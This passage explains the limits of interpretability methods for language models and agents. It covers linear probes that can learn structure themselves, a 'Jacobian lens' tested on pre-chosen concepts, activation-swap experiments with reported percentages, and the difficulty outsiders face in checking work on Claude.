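A probe learns from labels that the researcher supplies, so it may learn to solve the problem itself. If it has 5,000 weights and only 1,000 examples, it can usually fit any labels, even random ones. Testing the probe on new examples reveals this overfitting, but a probe can pass that test and still mislead the researcher. In the robot that uses a table of shelves and turns, the activations identify the shelf. Each shelf serves one room, so a probe can learn to name the room and will be right on new runs as well. The researcher may then conclude that the network represents rooms, when the link between shelves and rooms is in the probe. Richens and colleagues point out that the model of the world could be in the agent, in the probe or in the two together.

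One check is to train a second probe on arbitrary labels, such as a colour for each shelf. If it learns the colours as easily as the first probe learned the rooms, the first probe's success shows only that the activations identify the shelf.

The Jacobian lens avoids the problem of labels because the researchers calculate it from the model's own effect on its output. But it can find only concepts that match single items in the model's vocabulary. Also, someone who searches long lists of words at many layers will often find one that seems to fit. Gurnee and colleagues address this second problem by choosing the word beforehand. When they told a model to think about citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" appeared in the lens. In such tests, the chosen concept almost never appeared without the instruction.

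They also tested how much of what a probe finds affects the model's answer. For 90 questions with an unspoken middle step, they built a probe for that step and divided it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part made up about 10% to 15% of the probe. Swapping it changed the answer as expected in 61% of cases. Swapping the outside part did so in 28%, and in 6% when they held the J-space fixed. The objection is therefore partly right, since most of what this probe picked up had little effect on the answer, but the model did use the part inside the J-space.

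Interventions also have weaknesses. A strong injection can push a network into a state it would never reach by itself, which sometimes made Lindsey's models produce garbled text. If a swap has no effect, the model may still be using another copy of the same information, as it seems to have done when it continued the Spanish passage. Richens and colleagues also see a risk of circular reasoning, because researchers often take sensible changes in behaviour after an intervention as proof that an agent has a model of the world, yet expecting such changes comes close to assuming that it has one.

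The work on Claude is also hard for outsiders to check, because they don't have access to the model's activations. Anthropic has released its code and a demonstration on open models, so others can at least try the method on other models. It also invited outside commentaries. In one of these, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) say that the researchers revised the study partly in response to their questions.
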